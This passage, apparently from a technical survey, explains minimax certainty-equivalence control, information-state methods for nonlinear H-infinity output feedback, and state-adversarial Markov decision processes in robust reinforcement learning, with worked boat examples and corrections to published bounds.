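The correction is large when the peak is flat, because very different states are then nearly as bad as x̂ and a small change in the evidence moves the worst state a long way. As the curvature goes to zero, the gain grows without limit, which is also where uniqueness fails. In a nonlinear problem, the curvature depends on the whole function W, so this equation does not by itself give a filter with finitely many variables.

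### The linear case

For the linear plant of the previous section, V(x) = xᵀXx, where X solves the control Riccati equation. Try a cost-to-come of the form

W(t, x) = −γ²(x − x̌)ᵀY⁻¹(x − x̌) + constant,

where x̌ is its peak and the constant depends on the record but not on x. Substituting this into the equation for ∂W/∂t and comparing the quadratic terms shows that dY/dt equals the left-hand side of the estimation Riccati equation, so Y solves that equation once it stops changing. The terms linear in x give the motion of the peak:

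dx̌/dt = Ax̌ + B2u + γ⁻²YC1ᵀC1x̌ + YC2ᵀ(y − C2x̌).

The third term on the right has no counterpart in a Kalman filter. It pushes the estimate away from the target, because a plant that has been far off target has already produced output energy, which counts in the opponent's favor.

The sum to maximise is

xᵀXx − γ²(x − x̌)ᵀY⁻¹(x − x̌).

Its curvature has the sign of X − γ²Y⁻¹, so it has a single peak exactly when γ²Y⁻¹ − X is positive definite. Multiplying on both sides by Y^½ shows that this holds exactly when every eigenvalue of Y^½XY^½ is below γ². That matrix has the same eigenvalues as XY, so this is equivalent to the coupling condition ρ(XY) < γ².

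If some eigenvalue exceeds γ², V + W is unbounded above. The opponent could then already have made the total cost arbitrarily large, even against a controller that observes the full state from this moment on, so no controller achieves that γ.

Setting the slope of the sum to zero gives (I − γ⁻²YX)x̂ = x̌, and therefore

x̂ = (I − γ⁻²YX)⁻¹x̌ = Zx̌.

The matrix Z maps the peak of the cost-to-come to the worst-case state. Bernhard derives the whole output-feedback solution from the nonlinear principle in this way in an encyclopaedia article on linear-quadratic games. The derivation also covers finite-horizon problems, where the coupling condition must hold at every moment of the interval.

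For the boat with μ = 1, where the reading error has the same weight as the current, X = Y = γ/√(γ² − 1) and the formula becomes

x̂ = x̌(γ² − 1)/(γ² − 2).

At γ = 2 this is x̂ = 1.5x̌. Suppose the cost-to-come peaks at 10 metres. The table shows the two parts of the sum without the constant.

| State x | V, future cost | W, past cost | V + W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115.5 | 0 | 115.5 |
| 15 | 259.8 | −86.6 | 173.2 |
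| 20 | 461.9 | −346.4 | 115.5 |

The opponent loses 86.6 in the past and gains 144.3 in the future by moving from 10 to 15 metres. Beyond 15 metres, it would lose more from the extra disturbance than it would gain. The crew therefore steers as if the boat were 15 metres off.

With the same x̌ and a stricter target of γ = 1.5, the crew would have to steer for 50 metres. At γ = 10 it would steer for 10.1 metres, almost the same as an LQG controller. At γ = 1.2 the formula gives −7.9 metres, but V + W is smallest there and grows without limit in both directions, so there is no worst-case state. This is why the filter gain in the previous section was negative.

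### From risk-sensitive control to differential games

Minimax control of uncertain systems is older than the H-infinity problem. *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* (2023) traces it to Witsenhausen's 1966 doctoral thesis, and the use of information states in minimax output feedback to a 1973 article by Bertsekas and Rhodes. W is an information state, a summary of the record that suffices for optimal decisions.

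The idea of steering by an estimate that depends on future costs came from stochastic control. Whittle, in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control* (1981), generalised earlier work by Jacobson, who had connected exponential cost criteria with deterministic differential games. Whittle kept the linear plant, the quadratic cost G and the Gaussian noise, but replaced the average of G by a criterion that depends on a parameter θ, with −θ measuring risk aversion. Writing λ for −θ, the criterion is

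(2/λ) log E[exp(λG/2)].

For small λ this is approximately the average of G plus λ/4 times its variance, so a risk-averse controller accepts a somewhat higher average to avoid very bad outcomes.

The link with H-infinity control is a matter of collecting exponents. White noise of unit strength gives a disturbance history w a weight proportional to exp(−½∫‖w‖² dt). If G is the energy of z, the average inside the logarithm adds up terms of the form

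exp( (λ/2) ∫ (‖z‖² − γ²‖w‖²) dt ), with γ² = 1/λ.

The exponent is the H-infinity criterion multiplied by a constant. The integral of the exponential of a quadratic function equals the exponential of its maximum, times a factor that does not depend on the data. Minimising Whittle's average is therefore the same as minimising the maximum over disturbances. For the boat with μ = 1, the critical γ² is 2, so the criterion stops being finite once λ passes ½.

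Whittle calls the quantity ∫‖z‖² − γ²‖w‖² "stress". His controller splits the stress into a past and a future part, which play the roles of W and V, and applies the state-feedback law at the state where their sum has its extreme value. This state is the minimum-stress estimate, a name that fits a risk-seeking controller (θ > 0), for which the extreme value is a minimum. For a risk-averse controller it is a maximum, and the estimate is x̂.

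Whittle's result holds because integrals of Gaussian functions behave like maxima, so it requires a linear plant and a quadratic cost. The proof above does not use probability and requires neither assumption. Bernhard set out the principle in a 1990 research report, and his 1991 book with Başar made it a main tool of the game approach to H-infinity control.

*Application of the min-max certainty equivalence principle* (1991) treats sampled data, where the plant moves continuously but is measured only at separate instants. The same procedure applies, because the measurements still determine which histories are possible. Between measurements, the term −YC2ᵀC2Y drops out of the equation for Y, so uncertainty grows faster. Each measurement then instantly narrows the peak of W.

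In the boat example, the crew can wait only a limited time for a reading. If they know their position exactly at time 0 and then receive no readings, dY/dt = 1 + Y²/γ², so Y = γ tan(t/γ). The coupling condition Y < γ²/X fails after 2.09 units of time at γ = 2 and after 1.26 at γ = 1.5. After that, even perfect readings cannot restore the guarantee.

The discrete-time version followed in *A discrete-time min-max certainty equivalence principle* (1995), which builds on both Whittle and James. *Min-max certainty equivalence principle and differential games* (Bernhard and Rapaport, 1996) extended the continuous-time principle to nonlinear games whose end time is not fixed, such as a pursuit that ends at capture. It includes an example where the principle gives an optimal control in one region of the state space, where the maximiser is unique, but the optimal controller is not certainty-equivalent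 in the other region, where the maximiser is not unique. *A Min-Max certainty equivalence principle for non-linear discrete-time control problems* treats that more general setting in discrete time.

More recently, *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) approximates the value function with a piecewise quadratic function and uses certainty-equivalence controllers as a heuristic. The resulting controllers are suboptimal but have a guaranteed bound on the worst-case gain.

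### Feared value

The match between Whittle's averages and Bernhard's maxima is part of a wider correspondence. Bernhard (1996), in *A separation theorem for expected value and feared value discrete time control*, builds on work by Maslov and Quadrat to develop a version of probability theory in which maximum replaces addition and addition replaces multiplication. Its basic object is the cost density κ(w), a function that is never positive and whose largest value is 0. A disturbance with κ = 0 is free for the opponent, and one with κ = −∞ is impossible. The feared value of a quantity ψ is

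F ψ = max over w of [ψ(w) + κ(w)],

which takes the place of the expected value.

| Probability | Cost measure |
|---|---|
| density p(w) with integral 1 | cost density κ(w) with maximum 0 |
| expected value, ∫ψp dw | feared value, max of ψ + κ |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) for disjoint events | K(A or B) = max of K(A) and K(B) |
| independent densities multiply | independent cost densities add |
| P(A and B) = P(A given B) · P(B) | K(A and B) = K(A given B) + K(B) |

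The H-infinity penalty −γ²‖w‖² is a cost density and corresponds to a Gaussian. If a spoofer can shift a reading by up to 100 metres, the shift has a cost density of 0 inside that range and −∞ outside it. When every disturbance has a cost density that takes only the values 0 and −∞, the feared value is the worst case over the allowed sets.

Conditioning works as it does in probability. In the one-move ship example the offset x and the reading error v have cost densities −γ²x² and −γ²v², and the crew reads y = x + v. Adding the two with v = y − x, and subtracting the maximum so that the result is again a cost density, gives

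q(x) = −2γ²(x − y/2)².

The most plausible offset is half the reading, and the penalty for departing from it has doubled. A Gaussian calculation with equal variances gives the same centre and halves the variance.

Repeating this conditioning at each step gives a filter. For each new state x′, the filter takes the largest value of q(x) + κ(w), where q is the current density, over the pairs (x, w) that lead to x′ and would have produced the reading y. It then subtracts the overall maximum, which is the cost density of that reading given the earlier record. The result is the cost-to-come shifted so that its peak is 0. Bernhard considers this normalisation the improvement over earlier papers, because it makes the minimax formulas the same as the stochastic ones, with F in place of E.

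Bernhard's separation theorem for discrete time uses the function

S(x, u) = F over w of V(next state) + q(x),

the worst total if the present state is x and the controller applies u, with the future valued as though the controller could see the state from the next step on. The theorem requires a sequence of numbers R, one for each time and ending at 0, such that at every time t and for every history

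max over x of min over u of S + R(t) = min over u of max over x of S + R(t + 1).

The optimal control u then minimises the maximum of S over x. The difference R(t) − R(t + 1) is the loss at time t from choosing u without knowing x, and it must be the same for every record. If the loss is always zero, and the same u solves both sides, the theorem becomes certainty equivalence. Bernhard notes that this happens, for instance, when S is convex in u and concave in x.

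The ship example shows that discrete time needs this stronger condition. A crew that knew x would always finish on track, so V = 0, and V + q has a unique peak at y/2 for every γ. Certainty equivalence gives u = −y/2, the best rule from the first section. But

S(x, u) = (x + u)² − 2γ²(x − y/2)²

is concave in x only if γ² > ½. Below ½ the opponent can make S arbitrarily large whatever u the crew picks, and the unique worst-case state is of no help. In continuous time the controller commits itself only for an instant, during which the state can hardly move, and uniqueness is enough.

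The stochastic theorem has the same form, with integrals over x in place of maxima, but its hypothesis is much harder to satisfy. The hypothesis holds for linear plants with quadratic costs, where R measures the cost of estimation error and the Kalman filter's error does not depend on the readings. Bernhard saw little hope of finding other cases. A maximum depends only on the worst state, while an average gives weight to every possible state, and each may require a different control.

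The calculus also bears on whether the minimax result should be called "separation". The H-infinity estimator depends on C1, the weights on the controller's goals, so it seems to mix estimation with control. Bernhard removes the running cost by adding a state variable that accumulates it, leaving only a terminal cost. The filter for q then contains only the dynamics, the measurements and the cost densities of the disturbances, just as a stochastic filter contains their probability law. In the linear case, setting C1 = 0 turns the equation for Y into the Kalman filter's. On this view LQG is the exception, because adding a quadratic running cost doesn't change its filter.

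## When the worst-case state is not unique: control by information state

Under Bernhard's principle, the crew steers as if the ship were in the worst-case state, the one that maximizes V + W. The proof requires this state to be unique, but even a very simple ship can produce a record for which two states are equally bad.

A receiver reports the yacht's distance from its track but not which side it is on. In units of 100 metres, the reading is 1, so the true offset x is +1 or −1. The crew can make one more sideways shift u before the harbour mouth, and the cost is the squared final offset, (x + u)². A crew that knew x would finish on track, so V = 0 in both states. If the record fits both sides equally well, the cost-to-come W is also the same in both states, so V + W has two maximisers.

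A crew that applies the principle anyway picks one of the two states and steers for it. If it picks +1, it shifts by −1, and a ship that was really at −1 ends at −2, for a cost of 4. Steering for −1 risks the same cost. Staying put costs 1 in either case, and no other shift guarantees less, because any shift moves the ship further from 0 in one of the two cases. The best control is therefore u = 0, although it would not be the best choice for either state if the crew knew which one it was in.

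Now suppose the record favours the right-hand side, so that W(+1) exceeds W(−1) by d. The best shift makes the two totals equal, so u = −d/4 for d up to 4. The table shows how much the guaranteed cost exceeds W(+1).

| Lead d of W(+1) | Best shift | Cost with the best shift | Cost when steering for the worst-case state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
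| 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Certainty equivalence is optimal when d ≥ 4. When 0 < d < 4, the worst-case state is unique, but choosing the control for that state alone is still suboptimal, because shifting the control fully would make the other state the worse one.

In continuous time, a problem arises only when two states tie exactly for the largest V + W, but the opponent can hold the crew at a tie. Each time the crew switches to the state that is currently worst, V + W for the other state may start to grow, so the worst total can keep rising.

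James (1994), in *On the certainty equivalence principle and the optimal control*, gives examples in which the certainty-equivalence controller, which steers by the worst-case state, is optimal and others in which it is not. In Bernhard and Rapaport's 1996 game, this controller is optimal only in the region where the worst-case state is unique.

### The cost-to-come function as the state of a new game

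In the table, the best shift depends on both values of W, not just on which is larger. James and Baras (1995), in *Robust H∞ Output Feedback Control for Nonlinear Systems*, base a general solution on this fact. Their controller keeps the whole function W, which becomes the state of a new game. Earlier authors had assumed a form for the estimator and then looked for a controller to go with it. This gave only sufficient conditions, so their method could miss a solution that existed.

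Let the plant move from x to f(x, u, w) at each step, with running cost L(x, u, w) and terminal cost M(x). The crew orders u, and then the reading y = h(x, w) arrives. The cost-to-come of each possible next state x′ is

W⁺(x′) = max of [W(x) + L(x, u, w)] over all pairs (x, w) with f(x, u, w) = x′ and h(x, w) = y.

If no pair fits, W⁺(x′) = −∞. The update uses only u, y and the old function, and the crew knows all three, so it observes this new state perfectly.

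In the new game, the opponent chooses the next reading instead of the disturbances, and the update selects the most damaging disturbances that could have produced that reading. This does not change the worst cost, because the crew's orders depend only on the record, so for a fixed record the opponent can optimise over the hidden histories without changing any order. The worst cost of a voyage is then the largest value, over all records, of the maximum of W + M at the end.

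Dynamic programming now works backwards from the end. Let U(t, W) be the worst total cost when the cost-to-come at time t is W and the crew plays optimally from then on. Bernhard's 1996 paper gives the recursion as

U(T, W) = max over x of [W(x) + M(x)]
U(t, W) = min over u of max over y of U(t + 1, W⁺).

The optimal control is the u that attains the minimum. The ship example has one move left, and U(T − 1, W) equals W(+1) plus the third column of the table. In Bernhard's normalised version, which keeps the peak of W at 0, the maximum over y becomes a feared value, so the opponent incurs an explicit penalty for an implausible reading.

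Certainty equivalence is the special case in which U(t, W) = max over x of [V(t, x) + W(x)]. At the tie in the ship example, with W equal to 0 in both states, the right-hand side is 0 and U is 1. The difference comes from not knowing the side. Baras and Patel (1995), in *Reduced Complexity Output Feedback Nonlinear H∞ Controllers and Relation to Certainty Equivalence*, show that for problems without a fixed end, replacing V with another function of x cannot repair the formula, because the only function of x that can make it hold for every W is V itself.

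For a voyage without a fixed end, with L = ‖z‖² − γ²‖w‖², James and Baras replace the recursion with an inequality. They look for a function U such that

U(W) ≥ max over x of W(x), and U(W) ≥ min over u of max over y of U(W⁺).

They also require U(−b) = 0 for some function b ≥ 0 with b(0) = 0. If the crew starts from W = −b and always applies the minimising u, U stays at or below 0, and therefore so does W. The total output energy is then at most b(x₀) plus γ² times the disturbance energy, where b(x₀) allows for the starting state.

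The inequality is also necessary. If any output-feedback controller achieves the level γ, then some U satisfies the inequality, and a controller that uses only W also achieves γ. The result has the same three parts as the linear theory: an update for W, an inequality for U, and a coupling condition, which requires W to stay in the set where U is finite. For the linear plant, these correspond to the two Riccati equations and ρ(XY) < γ². James and Baras also prove that the closed loop is stable under detectability and reachability conditions, which they describe as hard to check in practice.

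### What the new state costs

W is a function of x, and U is a function of W. James and Baras call their solution "doubly infinite dimensional".

Computing U by brute force is infeasible even for the boat, whose state is a single number. If W is described by its values at 100 offsets, and each value can take only 10 levels, a table of U needs 10¹⁰⁰ entries. In continuous time, W evolves according to a partial differential equation, and U must satisfy an inequality on a space of functions. James and Baras do not expect this inequality to have smooth solutions in general.

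The theory therefore establishes what an optimal controller must remember, but it seldom provides a controller that is practical to implement. Most later work gives up optimality or restricts the plant.

### Keeping a guarantee without the full solution

In *Structural properties of minimax policies for a class of differential games* (1993), Didinsky, Başar and Bernhard extended certainty equivalence to problems in which the worst-case state trajectory is not unique, and called the extension generalised certainty equivalence. The resulting controllers keep the upper value bounded, so the opponent cannot drive the cost to infinity, but the bound they guarantee may not be the smallest possible.

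Helton and Vityaev (1995), in *A New Type of HJBI Inequality Governing Situations Where Certainty Equivalence Fails*, study records that leave exactly two worst-case states, as in the ship example. They replace Isaacs' equation, which follows one state at a time, with an equation on pairs of states, and obtain necessary and sufficient conditions for this case. The new equation has twice as many variables, but solving it takes far less computation than solving an equation on functions. It does not cover records that leave three or more worst-case states.

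Baras and Patel keep W but avoid computing U. The designer picks a function V̄(x) ≥ 0 with V̄(0) = 0 to stand in for the future cost, and defines

J(x, u) = W(x) + max over w of [L(x, u, w) + V̄(f(x, u, w))].

The crew applies the u that minimises the maximum of J over x. If, for every W that can arise,

max over x of [W(x) + V̄(x)] ≥ min over u of max over x of J(x, u),

then the left-hand side never rises, whatever reading comes next, and the level γ is guaranteed. The minimisation is over ordinary controls and the maximisation over ordinary states, so nobody has to solve an equation on a space of functions. The controller is generally not optimal. If V̄ = V and the two sides are equal, it is the certainty-equivalence controller.

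The test can fail, for example when the distance-only ship drifts according to x′ = x + u + w, the running cost is x² + u² − γ²w², and V̄ grows equally with distance on both sides. If W ties at +y and −y, any rudder order moves the ship further out from one of those two positions. The right-hand side then exceeds the left by at least y², so no such V̄ passes.

*Using suboptimal state feedback controllers in certainty equivalence measurement feedback* (Dower and Helton, 1999) extends the information-state method to functions V that satisfy Isaacs' condition only as an inequality. Such functions can be much easier to find than exact solutions, and they correspond to state-feedback controllers that are safe but not optimal.

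### When a few numbers are enough

For a linear plant with quadratic costs, W is a parabola, so the position and height of its peak describe it completely. *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* (2024) identifies another class of plants for which W reduces to a short list of numbers. If each reading leaves at most m possible states, the crew needs only the reading and m numbers, one cost-to-come for each possible state. Any plant with a finite state space meets this condition.

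The main example is the ship with the distance-only receiver. Similar ambiguities arise when a controller aims an antenna by signal strength, which falls off equally on both sides, or balances a pendulum using only its height. Write r₊ and r₋ for the cost-to-come of the states +y and −y. After an order u and a new reading y′, the new numbers are

r′(s) = y² + u² + max over j of [r(j) − γ²(sy′ − jy − u)²],

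where s and j are each +1 or −1 and stand for the new side and the old one.

Staying put was the best response to the tie on the last move, but not when many moves remain. If the sea is calm and the crew keeps u = 0, every reading is the same and the cost grows forever, so the crew has to move to find out where it is. The word "dual" in the paper's title refers to these two roles of control, regulating and experimenting.

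The paper's rule is to assume the side with the larger r and shift towards the track by 0.7 of the reading. This guarantees an attenuation level below 4. The recursion shows how the rule corrects itself. In an example with γ = 4 and no disturbance, the reading starts at 1 with r₊ = r₋ = 0, and the crew guesses +1 and shifts by −0.7.

- If the guess was right, the next reading is 0.3, with r₊ = 1.49 and r₋ = −4.27. The crew continues on the same assumption.
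- If it was wrong, the next reading is 1.7, with r₋ = 1.49 and r₊ = −29.87. The crew reverses and shifts by 1.19 the other way.

Good steering also removes most of the information it relies on. After the correct guess, r₊ leads r₋ by 5.76, but one step later the reading is 0.09 and the lead is only about 0.52. A ship exactly on its track gives no information about the side, so after the next gust the crew must work out again which side the ship is on.

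The proof of the bound uses an upper estimate of U, the largest of three expressions:

1.7y² + r₊, 1.7y² + r₋ and 7y² + (r₊ + r₋)/2.

The last expression is the cost due to uncertainty about the side. It dominates when r₊ and r₋ are close, and no function of a single state could fill this role in the test of Baras and Patel. The total cost is at most 7x₀² plus 16 times the disturbance energy. A calculation with the same plant shows that a crew that sees the side can achieve any level above √2, about 1.41. The best level with distance-only readings lies between 1.41 and 4.

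The method needs readings free of continuous noise. It would still apply if a spoofer could add only one of a few fixed offsets, because the crew could treat the current offset as part of the state. If the spoofer can add any offset within a range, there are infinitely many possible states, and the information state is generally infinite-dimensional again.

### A linear plant that is one of several

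*Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control*, also from 2024, allows continuous noise in the measurements but requires linear dynamics. The designer lists finitely many linear models, and the opponent chooses which one is true as well as all the disturbances. Under model i the cost-to-come has the form

W(x) = rᵢ − (x − x̂ᵢ)ᵀSᵢ(x − x̂ᵢ),

where Sᵢ is a fixed matrix. The crew therefore runs one H-infinity observer for each model to get x̂ᵢ and keeps one number rᵢ beside it. Two models with two states each need six numbers. The number rᵢ grows with the cost that the ship would have incurred under model i and shrinks when a reading disagrees with what observer i predicted.

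If the crew can see the state, the observers are unnecessary. At each step, rᵢ then adds the running cost minus γ² times the squared difference between the next state and model i's prediction of it. Every rᵢ can be computed from one matrix that accumulates products of past states and controls, and the size of this matrix does not depend on the number of models.

With a finite information state, the designer must still compute U, which rarely has a closed form. The paper approximates U with a piecewise quadratic upper bound that has one piece for each pair of models, much like the three expressions for the ship. The paper's controller picks the model with the largest rᵢ, applies that model's control gain for τ steps, and then chooses again. Once the designer has fixed the gains, standard optimisation software can check whether the bound holds for a given γ.

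One example is a delayed integrator whose state is visible but whose control has an unknown sign. It can be written in two ways that give identical responses from control to output. If the sign acts as the control enters the plant, its effect appears in the state after one step, and the software certifies γ = 6 with τ = 1. If the sign acts one step later, its effect takes two steps to appear. The paper proves that a condition needed for τ = 1 then cannot hold, and the first certificate found has τ = 2 and γ = 11.2. The certified bound thus depends on how soon a control input produces evidence about the sign.

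The main numerical example uses output feedback and two unstable models. After a step in the control, both respond almost identically at first but eventually drift in opposite directions, so a controller cannot safely wait for the difference to become obvious. The design succeeds with τ = 4 and γ = 20.

In simulations of the harder of the two models with random noise, the paper compares this controller with a self-tuning LQG controller, which estimates the model as it runs and acts on the estimate. The self-tuning controller's output spikes at step 355 because a slowly growing component of the motion had built up before the controller could act against it. The minimax controller's output has no spikes like this, although its ratio of output to disturbance is higher at the start.

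The simulation is a single run with random noise, not worst-case disturbances. The measured ratio for the minimax controller stayed below 0.9, while the guaranteed bound is 20. The paper attributes much of this gap to the difficult model, whose presence in the list weakens the guarantee even when the true plant is well behaved. It leaves open how to choose a finite list that represents a continuous range of possible plants.

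## The state-adversarial Markov decision process

The controllers in the last three sections depend on a model of the plant, and the exact ones may have to store a whole function. A reinforcement-learning agent usually has no model, and its policy is often a neural network that takes only the latest observation as input. Zhang and colleagues introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) for such agents. In an SA-MDP, determining how much a worst-case adversary can hurt a given policy is fairly easy. Finding the best policy is harder, and in some problems no best policy exists.

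### How the model works

An SA-MDP has six parts, (S, A, B, R, p, β). All but B come from the ordinary MDP, and the reward R(s, a, s′) may depend on the next state. B assigns to each state s a set B(s) of states that the adversary may show the agent in place of s. An adversary is a function ν with ν(s) in B(s). The agent draws its action a from π(· | ν(s)), while the system moves from the true state s to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). In the older robust MDP model, the opponent instead chooses the transition probabilities and the agent sees the true state.

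In experiments with simulated robots, for example, B(s) lets the adversary change each number in the observation by at most ε. Without some limit, an adversary could make the observations useless.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary ν is deterministic, ignores the past and never changes. If the agent has no memory either, this assumption does not weaken the adversary. When the agent's policy π is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the states it may show the agent and its reward is minus the agent's reward. An MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, so some worst adversary is too.

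### The value of a policy under its worst adversary

Write Ṽ_π(s) for the total reward that policy π can expect from state s when its worst adversary is at work. It satisfies a Bellman equation:

Ṽ_π(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + βṼ_π(s′)]

The false state ŝ appears only inside π, and the true state s appears everywhere else. The adversary considers each state it may show, works out which actions the agent would then take, and picks the state that leads to the lowest total.

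One can solve the equation by putting any guess for Ṽ_π into the right-hand side, using the result as the next guess, and repeating. This works because the right-hand side is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most δ in every state. For any particular ŝ, the two totals contain the same rewards and differ only in the value of the next state, which is multiplied by β, so they differ by at most βδ. Taking the minimum over ŝ cannot widen the gap, because if every entry in one list is within βδ of the corresponding entry in another, the smallest entries are also within βδ of each other. Since the update leaves Ṽ_π itself unchanged, each round multiplies the error by at most β. At β = 0.99, 459 rounds are enough to reduce the error to a hundredth of its initial size.

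One can't find the best policy in the same way, because the agent in an SA-MDP can't choose its action separately in each true state, as it could in an ordinary MDP. The rule π(· | ŝ) applies in every true state that the adversary can disguise as ŝ, and a change to the rule that helps in one of these states may hurt in another.

### A problem where the best policy earns nothing

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with three states, S1, S2 and S3, arranged in a circle. In each state, the agent can stay or move on to the next one. It earns 1 for moving on from S1, for staying in S2 and for staying in S3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so earning 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversary may show any of the three states at any time. (The paper's list of transitions for S2 and S3 contradicts its own values. The rules given here reproduce the values.)

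Without an adversary, the best policy is to leave S1 and then stay in S2 or S3, which earns 100 from every state. An adversary can reduce this to zero by showing S2 when the agent is in S1, so the agent stays, and showing S1 when the agent is in S2 or S3, so the agent leaves.

An agent that chooses its action by coin toss at every step takes the right action half the time. It earns 50 from every state, with or without the adversary, because its actions don't depend on its observations. This policy is far from optimal in the ordinary MDP.

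Of the eight deterministic policies, six stay on some observations and move on others. The adversary can reduce their return to zero because it can always trigger the wrong action. The other two policies ignore the observation. Always staying earns 0 from S1 and 100 from S2 or S3. Always moving earns 33.67 from S1, 33.00 from S2 and 33.33 from S3.

This proves Theorem 3 of the paper, which states that in some SA-MDPs no deterministic policy does at least as well as a certain random one from every state. From S1, always staying is worse than flipping a coin, and always moving on is worse from all three states. In an ordinary MDP, for every random policy, some deterministic policy does at least as well from every state.

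### Why the best policy depends on the starting state

The same example proves Theorem 4, which states that an SA-MDP may have no memoryless policy that is best from every state. Always staying earns 100 from S2 and S3, the most any policy could earn. A policy that was best from every state would have to match this and also earn more than 0 from S1, so it would have to move on at least sometimes when it saw S1. But then the adversary could show S1 while the agent was in S2 or S3, and the agent would sometimes leave and earn less than 100.

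The adversary can show the same state all the time, which makes any policy act as if it ignored its observations. So no memoryless policy guarantees more than some policy that stays with a fixed probability q, whatever it observes. The table illustrates the trade-off with an original calculation of the value of such policies from each starting state.

| Probability q of staying | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
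|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Staying with probability q = 0.9 beats the coin from every state. From S1, the best q is about 0.9, because the agent must use the same q to leave S1 quickly and then to leave S2 and S3 as rarely as possible. From S2 or S3, the best q is 1.

If the designer knows how likely each starting state is, there is again a best policy. If S1 and S2 are equally likely, for instance, the best q is about 0.97, with an average value of about 65.2. If an opponent picks the starting state, the best q is again about 0.9, which guarantees a value of 60.7. Theorem 4 therefore means that the designer must decide how much each starting state matters before optimising the policy. Bernhard's control problem does not require this choice because the opponent chooses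 the starting state and the cost to minimise is a single number.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that policies with memory might do better. Kaplowitz and colleagues later used the same example to prove that, even among history-dependent policies, there may be none that is best from every state.

### How much a policy can lose

Theorem 5 bounds the damage in terms of how much the agent's behaviour changes when the adversary changes the observation. The total variation distance between two action distributions, D_TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no action in common. Let D be the largest value of D_TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)) over all states s and all ŝ in B(s), and let R_max be the largest absolute reward. Zhang and colleagues state that for every state s

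V_π(s) − Ṽ_π(s) ≤ αD, with α = 2[1 + β/(1 − β)²] R_max.

V_π is the policy's value without an adversary. A policy that acts the same way on every observation, like the coin in the example, has D = 0 and loses no value to the adversary.

At β = 0.99, the constant α is 19,802 R_max. But a policy's total reward always lies between −100 R_max and 100 R_max, so an adversary can't reduce it by more than 200 R_max. The bound is therefore useless once D exceeds about 0.01, meaning the adversary can shift the action probabilities by more than about one percentage point.

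The constant is also slightly too small, as an example worked out for this report shows. Let β = 0.5, and suppose there are two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 and leaves the state unchanged, while the second gives −1 and leads to a state where the reward is −1 forever. A policy that takes the first action whenever it observes the true state has a value of 2 without an adversary. If the adversary always shows an observation on which the policy takes the second action with probability 0.1, the value falls to 1.27, a loss of 0.73. Here α = 6 and D = 0.1, so the theorem's bound on the loss is only 0.6.

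A short argument gives a bound that does hold. Run the policy twice from the same state, once with true observations and once with false ones, and let the two runs share their random draws as far as possible. At each step, the runs choose different actions with probability at most D. Before they first differ, they earn the same rewards. After that, the gap between them is at most 2R_max/(1 − β). Adding up over all the times at which they might first differ gives

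V_π(s) − Ṽ_π(s) ≤ 2R_max D / [(1 − β)(1 − β + βD)].

In the example with β = 0.5, the right-hand side equals the actual loss, 0.727, so no smaller bound in terms of D, β and R_max is possible. Replacing the second factor in the denominator by 1 − β gives the simpler bound 2R_max D/(1 − β)². Theorem 5 is therefore correct with α = 2R_max/(1 − β)², which changes α by only one per cent at β = 0.99. The next table compares the bounds at β = 0.99 in units of R_max, where the largest possible loss is 200.

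| D | Theorem 5 as printed | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 19.8 | 18.2 |
| 0.01 | 198 | 100.5 |
| 0.1 | 1,980 | 183.5 |

Even the sharper bound permits half the largest possible loss when D is only 0.01. At β = 0.99, rewards matter for roughly 100 steps, and an agent with a 1 per cent chance of a wrong action at each step will probably take one in that time. If a single wrong action can ruin everything, as in the example, that is enough to cause the loss. In most tasks the agent can recover from one bad action and loses much less, but D does not measure whether it can recover.

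A small D also doesn't make a policy good, since the bound only compares the policy's performance with and without an adversary. The theorem is more useful for training, where it motivates a penalty on changes in the action distribution across B(s), than as a guarantee about a finished agent.

### Adversaries that cannot change the best action

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that robustness and good ordinary performance do not conflict in most practical tasks, although Theorem 4 seems to imply that they do. They say a small perturbation may fool the neural network but rarely makes the situation look like one that calls for a different action.

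Their argument uses the optimal action-value function Q\*(s, a), the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The best actions in s maximise Q\*(s, a). Li and colleagues define the intrinsic neighbourhood B\*(s) as the states in B(s) with exactly the same best actions as s. In an intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP), the adversary may show only states from B\*(s).

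In such a problem, the policy that is optimal without an adversary is also optimal against the worst adversary, from every state. It picks an action that is best for the state it sees, and that action is also best for the true state. It therefore earns as much as it would without an adversary, and no policy can earn more than that. So an optimal robust policy exists that is deterministic and memoryless, without losing performance when there is no adversary.

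This result depends mostly on the assumption. In the three-state example, S1 has a different best action from S2 and S3, so an intrinsic adversary may swap S2 and S3 but must leave S1 alone. This removes exactly the disguises that made the problem hard. At the harbour mouth, the spoofer could no longer make a yacht that is too far left look centred, because the centre calls for a different rudder order, but a real spoofer has no reason to follow this rule.

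### How rare are the excluded cases?

Li and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that B(s) and B\*(s) differ only in a few exceptional states. They prove that, if Q\* is continuous, every such state lies within ε of a state where two or more actions tie for best. If there are only finitely many tied states, the exceptional ones take up a volume proportional to εᵈ, where d is the dimension of the state space, which is tiny for small ε and large d. They add that in complex tasks one can treat the set of tied states as empty.

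But with finitely many actions, which their analysis assumes, this can't hold in any problem where observations matter, provided Q\* is continuous and the state space is in one piece. If different actions are best in different parts of the state space, those parts meet at a boundary, where the best actions tie because Q\* is continuous. Without ties, a single action would be best everywhere, and the agent could ignore its observations.

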